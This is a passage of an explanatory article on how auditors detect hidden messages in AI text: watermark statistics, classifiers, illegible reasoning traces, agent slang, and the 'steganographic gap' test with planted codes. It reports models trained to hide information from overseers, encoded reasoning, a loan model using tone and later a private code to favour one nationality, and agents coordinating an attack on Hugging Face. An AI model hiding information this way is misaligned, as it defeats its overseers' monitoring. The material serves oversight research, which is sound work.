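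If D is zero even given everything the auditor knows, each text is exactly as likely with a message as without one. Any test of the output alone will then flag senders and innocent models equally often, no matter how much text or computing power the auditor has. This is also a practical problem, because researchers have published methods for which D is zero in theory. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes the rise of "provably secure" methods as one of the main recent changes in the field.

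Such a guarantee is only as good as its definition of innocent text. Cachin points out that prisoners could hide a cipher perfectly among random bits, but no warden would let them exchange random bits. The survey similarly warns that text which matches a language model's own output may not pass for ordinary human text. The mismatch might expose a sender that pretends to be a person, but it would not help an auditor who already knows an AI wrote the text.

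### Comparing two sets of texts

Many auditors can read a model's output but not its probabilities. They can still use a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of texts come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses such tests to check whether a company is running the model it sells access to. The auditor collects responses from a trusted copy of the model and from the company's service, using the same range of prompts and the same settings.

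*DiFR* (2025) describes one version of the test, which measures the similarity of two responses by comparing them character by character or token by token. If the service runs the same model as the trusted source, its responses should resemble the trusted responses as much as they resemble each other. The auditor can then shuffle the labels "trusted" and "service" many times to see how large a difference chance would produce.

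The auditor has to compare responses to the same prompts. Pooling all the lender's summaries, for example, would hide the word-count code.

An auditor who can read the trusted copy's probabilities needs less text from the service. *DiFR* describes a test that compares one response to each prompt from the service with typically 100 from the trusted copy. The test scores each response by how highly the trusted model ranked its tokens, then sorts the responses to each prompt by score. If the two models are the same, the service's response is equally likely to land at any position, so if its responses cluster at either end across prompts, that is evidence of a difference.

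*DiFR* relies on still more information. A model uses random numbers to pick each token, and an auditor who knows the "seed" that generated them can rerun the model and predict nearly every token. In principle, this could expose even a sender for which D is zero, because the auditor checks whether those random numbers should have produced the text, rather than whether the text is plausible. The auditor needs cooperation from whoever runs the model. The check would also fail if the auditor's only copy of the model had learned to hide messages, since the copy would reproduce them.

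Even an honest service's output can't be predicted perfectly, because a hosted model can return different probabilities for the same prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) recorded such variation in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. To look for a real change, its method requests a single token many times from each of two services and averages the log probabilities. A shuffling test then checks whether the averages differ by more than the ordinary variation.

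A difference found by any of these comparisons may have a harmless cause. *You've Changed* (2025) measures psycholinguistic features of a model's text and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, to detect whether someone has modified the model. A software update or a new set of instructions could produce such a difference without any hidden message. A negative result does not rule out hidden messages, because further training can teach a model to hide them while shifting its output no more than ordinary training does, as Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) note in *Now You (Still) See Me*.

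| Test | What the auditor needs | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | The probability of the text with and without a message | This particular way of hiding messages |
| Rank in the trusted model | The trusted model's probabilities and one response per prompt | A difference from the trusted model |
| Two-sample test | Many responses from both sources to the same prompts | A difference between the sources |
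| Rerun with the same seed | The trusted model and the random numbers | A departure from what the model should have written |
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples with and without messages | A resemblance to the examples with messages |

### A hidden signal with a known key

Watermarks are useful for evaluating such tests because researchers know exactly which texts contain the signal. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company adds to its model's output to identify the text later. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key and the preceding token determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "marked". The model then favours marked tokens when it picks the next one, but the text looks ordinary to anyone without the key.

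Suppose the key marks half of all tokens. In a text of T tokens without a watermark, about T/2 should be marked, with a standard deviation of √T/2. A detector with the key counts the marked tokens, G, and calculates

z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2).

If 130 of 200 tokens are marked, z is 30/7.07, or 4.24. The probability of a value this high by chance is about 0.000011, or one in 90,000. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* estimates that an alarm threshold of z = 4 gives a false positive rate of 0.00003 and a recall of 98.6% for text of average entropy. Most misses come from low-entropy text, such as a well-known poem, where the model has few likely next tokens to choose from.

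This calculation treats every token as a separate coin toss, but the key always treats the same pair of tokens the same way. If a phrase occurs ten times, the detector counts the same tosses ten times. Suppose that repeated phrases leave only 100 of the 200 tokens independent, and 65 of those are marked. The marked share is still 65%, but z falls to 3.0 and the p-value rises more than a hundredfold, to about 0.0013.

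### A million checks on innocent text

Researchers had checked false positive rates on only about 500 texts without a watermark. At a rate of 0.00003, a sample that size would produce about 0.015 false alarms on average, so finding none would show very little. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested each of 100,000 Wikipedia texts, 256 tokens long, with ten different keys.

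These million checks produced far more false alarms than the z-test predicted. One unwatermarked text, a line about a genus of insects followed by a long run of identical formatting tokens, had a nominal p-value of 10⁻²¹.

Fernandez and colleagues replaced the z-test with the exact binomial probability, because the z-test relies on a bell curve that is inaccurate for short texts and rare events. If a key marks a quarter of all tokens and a text has 11 marked tokens out of 16, the z-score is 4.04, which corresponds to a probability of one in 38,000. The exact figure is about one in 3,500. They also counted each combination of a token and the tokens just before it only once. With both changes, the measured false positive rates matched the theory, except that they were slightly too high when the key ignored the preceding tokens.

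The corrected test can operate at very low false positive rates, but it misses many watermarks. At a false positive rate of 0.00001, it detected 41% of texts with a moderate watermark and 88% of those with a strong one. When Fernandez and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens at random, these figures fell to 5% and 58%. The test used a key that marked a quarter of the tokens according to the preceding token, and an auditor looking for an unknown code would not have the key.

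Trying many keys also makes false positives more likely. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves an upper limit on false positives that rises with the number of keys and falls as the text gets longer. If each of 1,000 keys has a false positive rate of 0.00003, about 3% of innocent texts will match at least one of them. The paper reserves some tokens for a separate mark that shows only whether a watermark is present, which makes the limit independent of the number of keys. A covert sender would not provide such a mark, so an auditor who tries many possible codes has to correct for all of them, as with the many possible spellings in the Bible codes.

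### Looking for a watermark without the key

An auditor who can choose the prompts can sometimes detect a watermark without the key. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for each of three families of watermark. All three tests use only the model's responses.

To detect marked tokens, Gloaguen and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. They varied the beginning of the sentence and, separately, the few tokens just before the fruit. In a watermarked model, those last few tokens determine which fruits are marked, so they affect the model's preference in the same way whatever the beginning of the sentence. An ordinary model may also prefer one fruit, but its preference should not depend much on those tokens. They calculated a p-value by shuffling the results.

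Another family of watermarks replaces the model's random numbers with a secret sequence, starting from a random point for each response. On average this leaves the probability of each response unchanged, so its designers hoped that nobody could detect it. But if the sequence has 256 starting points, the model can give at most 256 different responses to a prompt. If the same prompt were run 1,000 times, the model would give about 251 different responses, or about 791 with 2,048 starting points. An ordinary model would give 1,000 if the responses were long enough. D can therefore be zero for a single response and well above zero for 1,000 responses together.

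Watermarks in the remaining family switch off when the model reaches a sequence of tokens it has already used. Gloaguen and colleagues had the model choose between two fruits 75 times with the watermark off and 75 times with it on, then tested whether the proportions of the two fruits differed.

In the main results for three open models, the median p-value over 100 repetitions was at most 0.02 when the relevant watermark was present and always above 0.05 when it was not. This is good evidence that the tests can distinguish the families. It does not establish a low false positive rate, because a median above 0.05 means only that at least half of the repetitions gave no false alarm at that threshold.

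Gloaguen and colleagues also tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and found no evidence of a watermark. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135. However, the tests have no guaranteed power and could miss a watermark based on a new idea. The researchers estimate that each test costs less than $3, so an auditor could easily repeat them. But a sender that hides messages only in response to certain prompts would probably pass unless the auditor used one of those prompts.

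### Classifiers trained on examples

Most research on detecting hidden messages in text now uses trained classifiers, which learn from examples with and without messages. A classifier doesn't need the key, but it needs examples of text made with the same hiding method or a similar one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* lists 60 such detectors published since 2019, five of which can use large language models. Their results are hard to compare because researchers use different texts, models and measures of success.

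A single classifier can also perform very differently from one hiding method to another. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FADRW*, trained detectors on conversations from Reddit, X and Weibo in which fewer than 1% of the training texts contained a message. They measured success by F1, which is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the positive predictive value and R is recall. On Reddit, their detector had an F1 of 90% for one hiding method and 12% for another. The easy method gave 77% on Weibo and 74% on X. It also became harder to detect when it hid more, with F1 on Reddit falling from 90% at 0.24 bits per word to 44% at 4.88. The size of a message is therefore a poor guide to how visible it is.

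*STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) reports both F1 and how often its detector flags innocent text, which F1 does not measure. Dimgba and Williams took 104 responses from two language models and made versions of each with hidden messages. One method hid a bit in almost every token, while another replaced a few words with synonyms and hid only one to four bits in total. Their classifier used 17 features, mostly based on the probabilities that two other language models assigned to the text. They tested it only on responses whose topics were absent from its training data.

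| Texts | Flagged at the strict threshold | Flagged at the loose threshold | AUROC against clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 of 104 | 35 of 104 | – |
| Messages in token choices | 51 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 0.986 |
| Messages in synonyms | 1 of 104 | At least 72 of 104 | 0.725 |

At the strict threshold, the classifier caught half of the messages hidden in token choices but flagged messages hidden in synonyms no more often than clean text. The loose threshold caught most of the synonym messages but also flagged a third of the clean responses. The strict threshold's false positive rate is uncertain, because one false alarm in 104 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.02% and 5%. Even a 1% rate would be too high for some uses if real messages were rare.

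Dimgba and Williams also tested messages made of invisible characters, which a simple scan found every time. With those messages included, the classifier and the scan together had an F1 of 89%. That is only slightly better than the 86% a detector would have scored by flagging every text, since three quarters of the test texts contained a message.

### Innocent text from another source

Dimgba and Williams tested their classifier on new topics, but used the same hiding methods and the same two language models as in training. They warn that classifiers lose accuracy when the training and test texts come from different sources. Liu and colleagues trained and tested on each platform separately, so their results do not measure this loss.

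A small change of source can greatly alter the false positive rate. Suppose a classifier gives each text a score, innocent texts' scores follow a bell curve, and the threshold flags the highest 1% of them. If innocent texts from a new source average one standard deviation higher, perhaps because their style is less formal, the classifier will flag about 9% of them. If they average one standard deviation lower, it will flag only about 0.04%, but it will probably miss more hidden messages.

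An auditor should therefore measure the false positive rate on innocent text of the same kind the classifier will judge. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) did this for the related task of finding AI-written passages in parliamentary motions in two languages. Motions from 2021, and also from 2022 for one language, were known to be human-written because the public did not yet have modern language models. The classifier wrongly flagged one full text from this period in each data set.

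As expected, the false positive rate was somewhat higher when a single suspicious paragraph was enough to flag a motion, since each paragraph is another chance for a false alarm. If a classifier had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each paragraph, it would flag about 10% of innocent texts with 20 paragraphs.

Dimgba and Williams caution that a classifier that can tell human from AI writing may not be able to find hidden messages, since the texts with and without a message may come from the same model. Text that is certainly free of messages is also harder to find than text that is certainly human. An auditor can generate comparison text by running the model and picking the tokens with new random numbers. This text will contain no messages added by the model's usual operator, but it may still contain messages that the model has learned to hide. Anwar and colleagues argue that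 there is no known way to assemble a message-free sample of a model's reasoning traces.

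## Does strange-looking AI text indicate a code?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of these reasoning traces are very odd. Strange wording is weak evidence that a model is leaving itself information that its overseers cannot read, even though a trace would be a convenient place to do so. Training, imitation and ordinary habits of style can all produce strange text, and a sender that was good at steganography would avoid it.

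### No sample of innocent reasoning

Anwar and colleagues argue that building a reference distribution for reasoning traces is circular. The auditor would have to know which traces are innocent before collecting them, but the purpose of collecting them is to find that out.

An earlier version of the model, from before its developer trained it to reason, is a poor reference because that training is meant to change how the model writes. A word could become 50 times as common after training whether or not the model uses a code. Another company's model is no better, because normal reasoning differs a great deal between models and training methods.

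In practice, researchers usually ask whether a trace looks illegible or suspicious, and often have another language model decide.

### Odd words and unreadable reasoning

In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 model for deceptive behaviour and found that its reasoning traces used words such as "overshadow", "illusions" and "vantage" where they made little sense. Anwar and colleagues reprint one of these passages and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt to encode reasoning.

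A simple explanation for strange-looking text is that it is a by-product of training. Developers often train reasoning models by letting them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that end in a correct answer. The reward makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including words that contributed nothing. If "overshadow" happens to appear in slightly more successes than failures, the model will use it more, and the reward does not favour a return to normal English. Caleb Biddulph has called the result "vestigial reasoning", after organs that no longer have a function.

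An auditor could test whether the odd words matter by replacing them with neutral ones and letting the model continue from the edited trace. If the answers stay the same, the odd words probably had no effect. If the answers get worse, the odd words helped, though they might have been shorthand or a cue to keep thinking. Outsiders can't easily run this test on o3, because OpenAI does not release its raw reasoning.

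Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), a study of 14 reasoning models, includes a related test. Except for Anthropic's Claude models, the models often produced illegible reasoning but wrote their final answers in perfectly readable English. In the test, a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, and accuracy fell by 53%.

This suggests that the illegible parts were useful, but cutting them out also leaves a trace with gaps, unlike anything the model has learned to continue, which might hurt accuracy even if the missing passages were worthless. Jose also had models answer the same question repeatedly and found no correlation between how legible an attempt was and whether it succeeded. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions, so comparing attempts at the same question avoids confusing the effect of legibility with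 that of difficulty. Jose considered steganography, training artefacts and vestigial words as explanations, but the results do not show which is right.

### DALL-E 2's "hidden vocabulary"

Nonsense text can reliably affect a model without being part of a code. This was the main issue in a dispute over OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which generated images from written prompts but was bad at drawing text.

In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked DALL-E 2 for an image of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and the subtitles came out as gibberish. When they used pieces of the gibberish as new prompts, "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Another phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", produced bugs and pests about half the time and mostly other animals otherwise. Putting "eating" between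 the bird and bug phrases sometimes produced birds eating bugs. They concluded that DALL-E 2 seemed to have its own vocabulary.

The researcher Benjamin Hilton replied on Twitter that the phrases did not consistently keep their meanings in other prompts. His best guess was that the apparent meanings arose by chance, or perhaps because "Apoploe vesrreaitais" looks like the Latin name of a species. Other readers found a more specific reason in how the system splits unfamiliar words into tokens. "Apoploe" begins with the tokens "apo" and "plo", which also begin Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names for the swift and weaver families.

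Raphaël Millière then used this idea to make new words in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022). He joined fragments of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds into "uccoisegeljaros", which also produced pictures of birds. This is good evidence for the word-fragment explanation, because the explanation predicted the effect of a string that DALL-E 2 had never drawn.

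Daras and Dimakis had suggested something similar. They conjectured that CLIP, the text encoder DALL-E 2 used to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, gave "Apoploe vesrreaitais" numbers close to those for "bird". They acknowledged that reliable phrases were hard to find and that they had tried many prompts and selected parts of the resulting text. As with the rabbis' names in the Bible codes, successes selected this way do not show how often the method works.

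A fairer test would start with 20 captions and the gibberish that DALL-E 2 drew for each. Someone who had not seen the pairs would try to match the images produced from the gibberish to the captions. Guessing would get one right on average, and five or more about once in 270 tries. Daras and Dimakis instead gave individual examples, such as a whale's gibberish remark about food, which produced pictures of seafood when used as a prompt.

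### "The ledger remembers"

In September 2026 the Guardian's Robert Booth reported that AI agents were developing language that people struggled to follow. His source was a preprint by Emergence, a New York AI company that runs simulated towns in which agents hold jobs, earn money, vote and build reputations. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the relevant run placed 80 agents in eight towns for 16 days. Seven towns each used a single company's model, and the eighth used a mixture.

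Agents built on Mistral's model warned each other that "the ledger remembers", meaning that past behaviour would affect how others judged them. The phrase appeared more than 5,000 times. Claude agents called independent reviewers "cold hands", and one described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". Emergence's executive chair, Satya Nitta, says in Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) that nobody told the agents to invent a language and that other agents adopted the new terms.

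The share of messages that human reviewers could not follow in the first days reportedly reached about 55% for Gemini agents, 50% for OpenAI's, over 40% for Claude and 20% for DeepSeek. Messages from Mistral's agents remained broadly understandable. The study's most famous phrase therefore comes from one of the towns that people could understand, so a striking phrase is a poor guide to how much of a conversation people can't follow.

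Headlines about a secret language went beyond the evidence. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli (2026) points out that nobody has shown that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations. Baronchelli has studied shared conventions for 20 years and thinks some conventions were to be expected. In a 2015 experiment he ran with Damon Centola, pairs of people tried to give the same name to a face and earned a reward if they matched. No one could see what the whole group was doing, but in well-mixed groups a single name spread until everyone used it.

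SmarterArticles argues that the agents' language is compression, not a cipher. This fits "the ledger remembers", which conveys a lot in three words. It doesn't fit the sentence about cold hands, which has 13 words, while the plain version, "a paper that improved after each of three independent reviews", has ten. Imitation explains that sentence better, because language models tend to continue in the style of the text in front of them, and these agents read one another's messages for more than two weeks.

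Some of the difficulty may just come from how current models write. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that, compared with paraphrases, leading models overuse several features known to make English harder to process, including rare word sequences, nouns used as verbs, and inanimate subjects, like the paper that ate the hands. The effects were smaller in essays than in conversations.

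Emergence ran each town only once, so it is unclear how reliably such phrases would appear again. By late September it had not released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not test the explanations. With them, someone could check whether Mistral agents used "the ledger remembers" mainly when reputations were at stake, much as researchers compared dolphins' whistles with what the dolphins were doing. If the phrase turned up equally often in every situation, it would be closer to a verbal tic than a warning, but a count of 5,000 cannot show whether it did.

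### An opaque language that works

AI agents can develop languages that are unreadable but useful. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes GlossoGen, a platform for studying how this happens in controlled experiments. In one scenario, an alien called a Veyru falls ill. A stranger at its side can see the symptoms but doesn't know how to treat them, and must get instructions from a distant doctor. The patient gets worse if the stranger and doctor take too long to communicate.

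*GlossoGen* (2026) reports that sufficiently capable agents developed new, non-English languages when they had a limited communication budget and could discuss each case afterwards. The languages had productive rules for building words and sentences, and new agents could learn them. Some models that were too weak to create such a language could learn an existing one.

The doctor knows the symptoms only from the messages, so if the treatments suit the symptoms more often than guesses would, the messages must have carried the information. This is much better evidence of communication than a list of odd phrases. The agents in this experiment also had an innocent reason for using their own languages, since they were saving time and had no overseer to deceive. These languages are not steganography, because they look nothing like ordinary text, but a monitor who could not read them would still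 miss what the agents said.

### Language models as judges

A language model can grade far more text for legibility than people can. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) presents such a judge, which scores legibility and coverage, with a top score of 4. To test it, the researchers took a trace that a person had judged perfect and replaced its explanations with increasingly flowery or nonsensical language, and finally with random characters. The judge's scores matched the values or ranges they had set in advance.

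Making the traces worse is a reasonable way to check that the judge can recognise gibberish. It does not measure the judge's false positive rate or recall for hidden messages, because the researchers did not put a code in the traces.

The Emergence figures allow a rough estimate of the false positive rate for a judge that flags every message the human reviewers could not follow. If none of the messages contained a deliberate code, the rate would be about 55% for Gemini agents and 20% for DeepSeek agents. Even if the judge also caught every real code, a flag would multiply the odds that a message contains a code by only 1.8 for Gemini and 5 for DeepSeek.

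Recall could be just as poor. A judge of legibility would flag the lender's summaries no more often than innocent ones, because the code lies in the number of words. Anwar and colleagues note more generally that hidden messages can look entirely normal while harmless training artefacts look strange, so judging by appearance both misses codes and flags innocent text.

Agents can also coordinate dangerously in words that anyone can read. Baronchelli describes a message board that OpenAI's agents used during a safety test, where terms such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" came to affect what the agents did. These terms helped them organise projects that included an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A monitor that looked only for strange language could easily have missed these messages.

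*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) replaces part of the judge's opinion with a practical test, in which a weaker model continues a stronger model's reasoning from its opening portion. If the weaker model does well, the reasoning is probably legible to it, provided that it could not have solved the problem alone. If it does badly, the reasoning might be coded, or the problem might just be too hard for it. The test measures whether a trace is useful to a less capable overseer, but a trace that passes could still contain a second message in its choice of synonyms.

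### What unreadable text costs an overseer

Unreadable messages are a problem for an overseer even without evidence of a code. If people cannot follow 55% of an agent's messages, the overseer must either let those messages through and miss any harmful plan that appears only in them, or treat them all as suspicious and investigate more than half of the traffic. Better statistics about word frequencies would not remove this choice, because the overseer needs to know what the messages mean.

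Schmidt Sciences lists other problems. Messages between agents often help people work out how a system reached its answer, which is much harder if people cannot read the messages. People also cannot take over from an agent mid-task, because they cannot understand what it has already agreed with the other agents.

Developers can respond to illegible text without first deciding whether it is a code. In 2017 Facebook researchers trained two agents to negotiate with each other and found that their messages drifted into repetitive nonsense. The reward depended on the deal and did not favour normal English. SmarterArticles recounts that the researchers changed the training to keep the language humanlike, although news reports claimed they had shut down a secret language in alarm.

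Rewarding a model for text that looks readable to a judge has its own risk, because the model can earn the reward either by writing plainly or by hiding information in text that looks plain. Anwar and colleagues cite experiments in which training against an overseer led models to hide information this way.

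## Can a hidden message be detected by what its receiver gains?

An auditor who can run the receiver can measure whether a text changes what the receiver does, and whether it helps the receiver more than it helps a similar model that does not know the code. The auditor then does not have to judge the text by its appearance. These tests have worked well on codes that researchers planted. Their main weakness is that one model can gain more from a text than another simply because it is more capable.

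### Signalling without listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two requirements for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows positive listening if some message changes its behaviour. Positive signalling can develop without positive listening, even though informative messages are useless if nobody acts on them.

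Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to play a game. In each round, both players see a table of each player's reward for every combination of actions. Each player sends the other one symbol, without losing any reward, and then both act at the same time. Their interests partly overlap, so each could gain from knowing what the other is about to do. The players did not learn to communicate when the table was the same in every round, but when each round had a new random table, each player's messages began to predict that player's next action.

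The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before the listener saw it. The listener could no longer learn anything from the messages, but the senders' original messages predicted the senders' own actions as well as before. The table shows how strongly the original messages and actions were linked, using a score based on mutual information.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
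|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbols replace the messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The link arose because each player used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. To act well, each player needed those layers to sort the reward tables by which action suited each one, and the messages reflected this sorting by accident. The link appeared even when the researchers left the message output untrained, and it nearly vanished when a separate network produced the messages. The correlation was real but had an innocent cause, like the extra word in the lender's summaries of defaulters.

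The listeners had little reason to use the messages. A classifier predicted the opponent's action about as well without the message as with it, because the reward table already contained most of the information.

### Changing one message at a time

To test whether the receiver was listening, Lowe and colleagues held the reward table fixed, substituted each possible message in turn, and calculated how the receiver's choice of action changed. Gould's lamp in the beehive was the same kind of intervention. Lowe and colleagues call the result the causal influence of communication. It was within 2% of its value when the message has no effect in 89% of games with two actions, 98% with four, and 99.9% with eight.

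A test of whether the receiver uses a message should hold the situation fixed, because pooling different games can hide the effect. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always picks the best reply. If the best reply to each action is "left" in half the games and "right" in the other half, the receiver will go left half the time after either message. Messages and replies are then uncorrelated across games, even though the receiver relies on the message every time.

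Deleting the messages is a worse test than changing them, because a receiver that does badly with a blank message may just be reacting to unfamiliar input.

The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) accepts high causal influence as necessary and sufficient for positive listening. But *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand". By the original definition, a receiver counts as listening if one strange symbol disrupts its behavior. An auditor also needs to know whether the message helps the receiver, and whether anyone else could have read it.

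### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues measure both. Their starting point is usable information, which is how much a text improves the performance of a particular kind of agent on a particular task. Let X be what the agent already knows, Z the text, and Y the right answer. A utility function u scores the agent's answers, for example 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If V is the set of methods that the agent is able to use, U_V(Y | X) is the best average score it can achieve from X alone, and U_V(Y | X, Z) is the best it can achieve with the text as well. The usable information is

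I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X).

When the score is accuracy, the gain is how many percentage points the text adds to the agent's accuracy. The gain cannot be negative, because an agent can ignore a useless text.

Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase when someone processes a text, for example by deciphering it.

The auditor gives the same text to two agents. One is the receiver, which may know the code. The other is the sentinel, a trusted model of comparable ability that does not. The steganographic gap is the difference between their gains:

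Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

The normalised gap divides this by the receiver's gain:

Δ̃ = Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

Suppose the receiver solves 40% of a set of problems without a reasoning trace and 90% with one, a gain of 50 points. The sentinel goes from 40% to 50%, a gain of 10. The gap between the two gains is 40 points, and the normalised gap is 40/50, or 0.8, so the sentinel could not use four fifths of what helped the receiver. If the sentinel had instead gone from 30% to 80%, it would also have gained 50 points and the gap would be zero, even though it still solved fewer problems than the receiver.

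The normalised gap is unreliable when the receiver gains little. If the receiver gains 2 points and the sentinel none, the normalised gap is 1, its maximum, but chance could easily explain the result. The unnormalised gap depends on four accuracies. If each is near 50% and comes from 400 independent questions, the standard error of that gap is about 5 points, so a gap of 40 points would be overwhelming evidence of a difference and a gap of 8 would be weak evidence.

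This approach needs no reference distribution, so it can work on reasoning traces, and even on texts for which Cachin's relative entropy is zero. Anwar and colleagues show how the two theories are related. Suppose the task is to decide whether a text contains a message, half of them do, and the receiver always knows which. Let TV be the largest difference between recall and false positive rate that any test of the text could achieve. The best possible sentinel is then right with probability (1 + TV)/2, and the normalised gap is 1 − TV. When a message is perfectly hidden, TV is zero and the normalised gap is 1.

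The size of the gap also depends on how useful the hidden information is, not on how much of it there is. A single bit that records a default could produce a large gap, while even a long message would produce none if it were irrelevant to the task.

### Planted codes

In the main experiments, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track the state of a coin through a series of flips and penalised them for writing "heads" or "tails". One model learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another used those words too, but also wrote "East" for heads and "West" for tails. A third learned the task without a code. Each model was both sender and receiver, since it wrote the reasoning and then used it to answer.

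| Receiver's code | Sentinel's code | Receiver's gain (points) | Sentinel's gain (points) | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four words | None | 52 | about 4 | 0.92 |
| Four words | Two words | 52 | 37 | 0.29 |
| Two words | None | 50 | about 15 | 0.70 |
| None | None | 35 | 34 | 0.01 |

The gap was large when the sentinel lacked the code and close to zero when there was no code. The number of missing code words did not reliably predict the gap's size. The sentinel lacked two code words in both the second and third rows, but the gap was 0.29 in one and 0.70 in the other, presumably because a model that has the meaning of "Sun" can often infer the meaning of "East".

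When the researchers had the sentinel reason for longer about the traces with two code words, it worked out the code more often and the gap shrank. An auditor who gives the sentinel too little time will therefore overestimate how well a message is hidden.

Another experiment used Rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The receiver saw the plain reasoning and the sentinel saw the enciphered version. With numbers spelled out as words, the normalised gap rose from 0 to 1 as the share of enciphered words rose from none to all. Rot13 does not change digits, and when the researchers left the numbers as digits, the gap on mathematical problems never exceeded about 0.15, even with every word enciphered, probably because the sentinel could read the answer from the equations. The cipher then hid very little that mattered for the task, even though most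 people would call the enciphered text unreadable.

The same traces gave a large gap on a different task, noticing remarks the researchers inserted about the model being evaluated. The cipher did hide these remarks, because they were in words.

In the most realistic case, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model was writing programs with a backdoor, and the task was to find the secret input that activates it. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5, possibly because a close relative of the receiver can partly decode its cipher. This complicates the choice of sentinel, because a close relative is also the best match in ability.

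### A cue that anyone can read

Anwar and colleagues also tested a model that used a public cue. The model summarised loan applications and then decided from the summary alone whether to grant each loan. In its training data, Welsh applicants always got the loan and English applicants never did. A rule based on income and expenses would have been right only 70% of the time. The researchers penalised any mention of nationality and trained the model to write favourably about Welsh applicants and unfavourably about English ones. Its decisions were then about 90% accurate.

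With nationality removed from the applications, neither this model nor its untrained base model could guess an applicant's nationality from the summary. Neither gained anything, and the reported gap was 0.00. But both could use the summary to predict the loan decision with 88% accuracy. The trained model gained 11 points from the summary and the base model about 22, so the normalised gap was −1.00. The base model gained more because its guesses without the summary were worse, not because it understood the tone better.

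The result is correct, because a favourable tone is not a secret code. But the system is still unacceptable because applicants lose loans over their nationality, and an auditor who looks only for positive gaps would pass it. Public cues may also lead to private ones. In an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model in the same kind of task first learned to use tone and, after much more training, switched to a code that its base model could not read.

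### A poor sentinel

A sentinel that does badly for an unrelated reason will inflate the gap. In another loan experiment, the researchers taught models six different codes for nationality, and each receiver decided every case correctly. They trained a sentinel on 1,500 ordinary summaries. It was right 68% of the time on other ordinary summaries, which is about the highest accuracy possible without knowing the nationality. The gap, here the difference in accuracy between receiver and sentinel, should therefore have been about 32 points.

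The gap was 52 points for a code that put the headings in capitals for one nationality and in lower case for the other. These summaries were longer and more hedged than the ones the sentinel had learned from, and the sentinel tended to approve the loan whatever the applicant's finances. The researchers then had the sentinel rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% and the gap fell to about 35 points, so about a third of the original gap was not due to the code.

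For another code, the gap stayed near 50 points even after rewriting. In this code, summaries for one nationality listed invented problems, such as a missing credit history, which the receiver had learned to ignore. Anwar and colleagues consider this larger gap genuine because only the receiver knew the problems were false. That is reasonable, but the gap then measures both how far the summaries misled the sentinel and what they hid.

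A gap can appear without any hidden code if the receiver is more capable than the sentinel. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a text that is only a noisy copy of the right answer. A receiver that uses the text sensibly is right 69% of the time, while a sentinel so weak that it always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, a gap of 19 points. They suggest comparing several sentinels and treating a gap as stronger evidence if it persists with very capable ones. This check will be hardest to apply to the most capable models, since an auditor may have no trusted model that matches them.

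The test can also miss a code when the sentinel is weak. When a smaller model was the sentinel in the Rot13 experiment and few words were in cipher, the gap was negative, because the smaller model had more to gain from the readable part of the trace. That extra gain could offset a modest private advantage for the receiver.

### When the test works

The method requires an auditor who can intercept the message, replay it to both agents, and observe their responses safely, without irreversible effects in the real world. The message must also affect the receiver's performance before the test ends. A reasoning trace usually meets these conditions, but an instruction to do something next month doesn't meet the last one.

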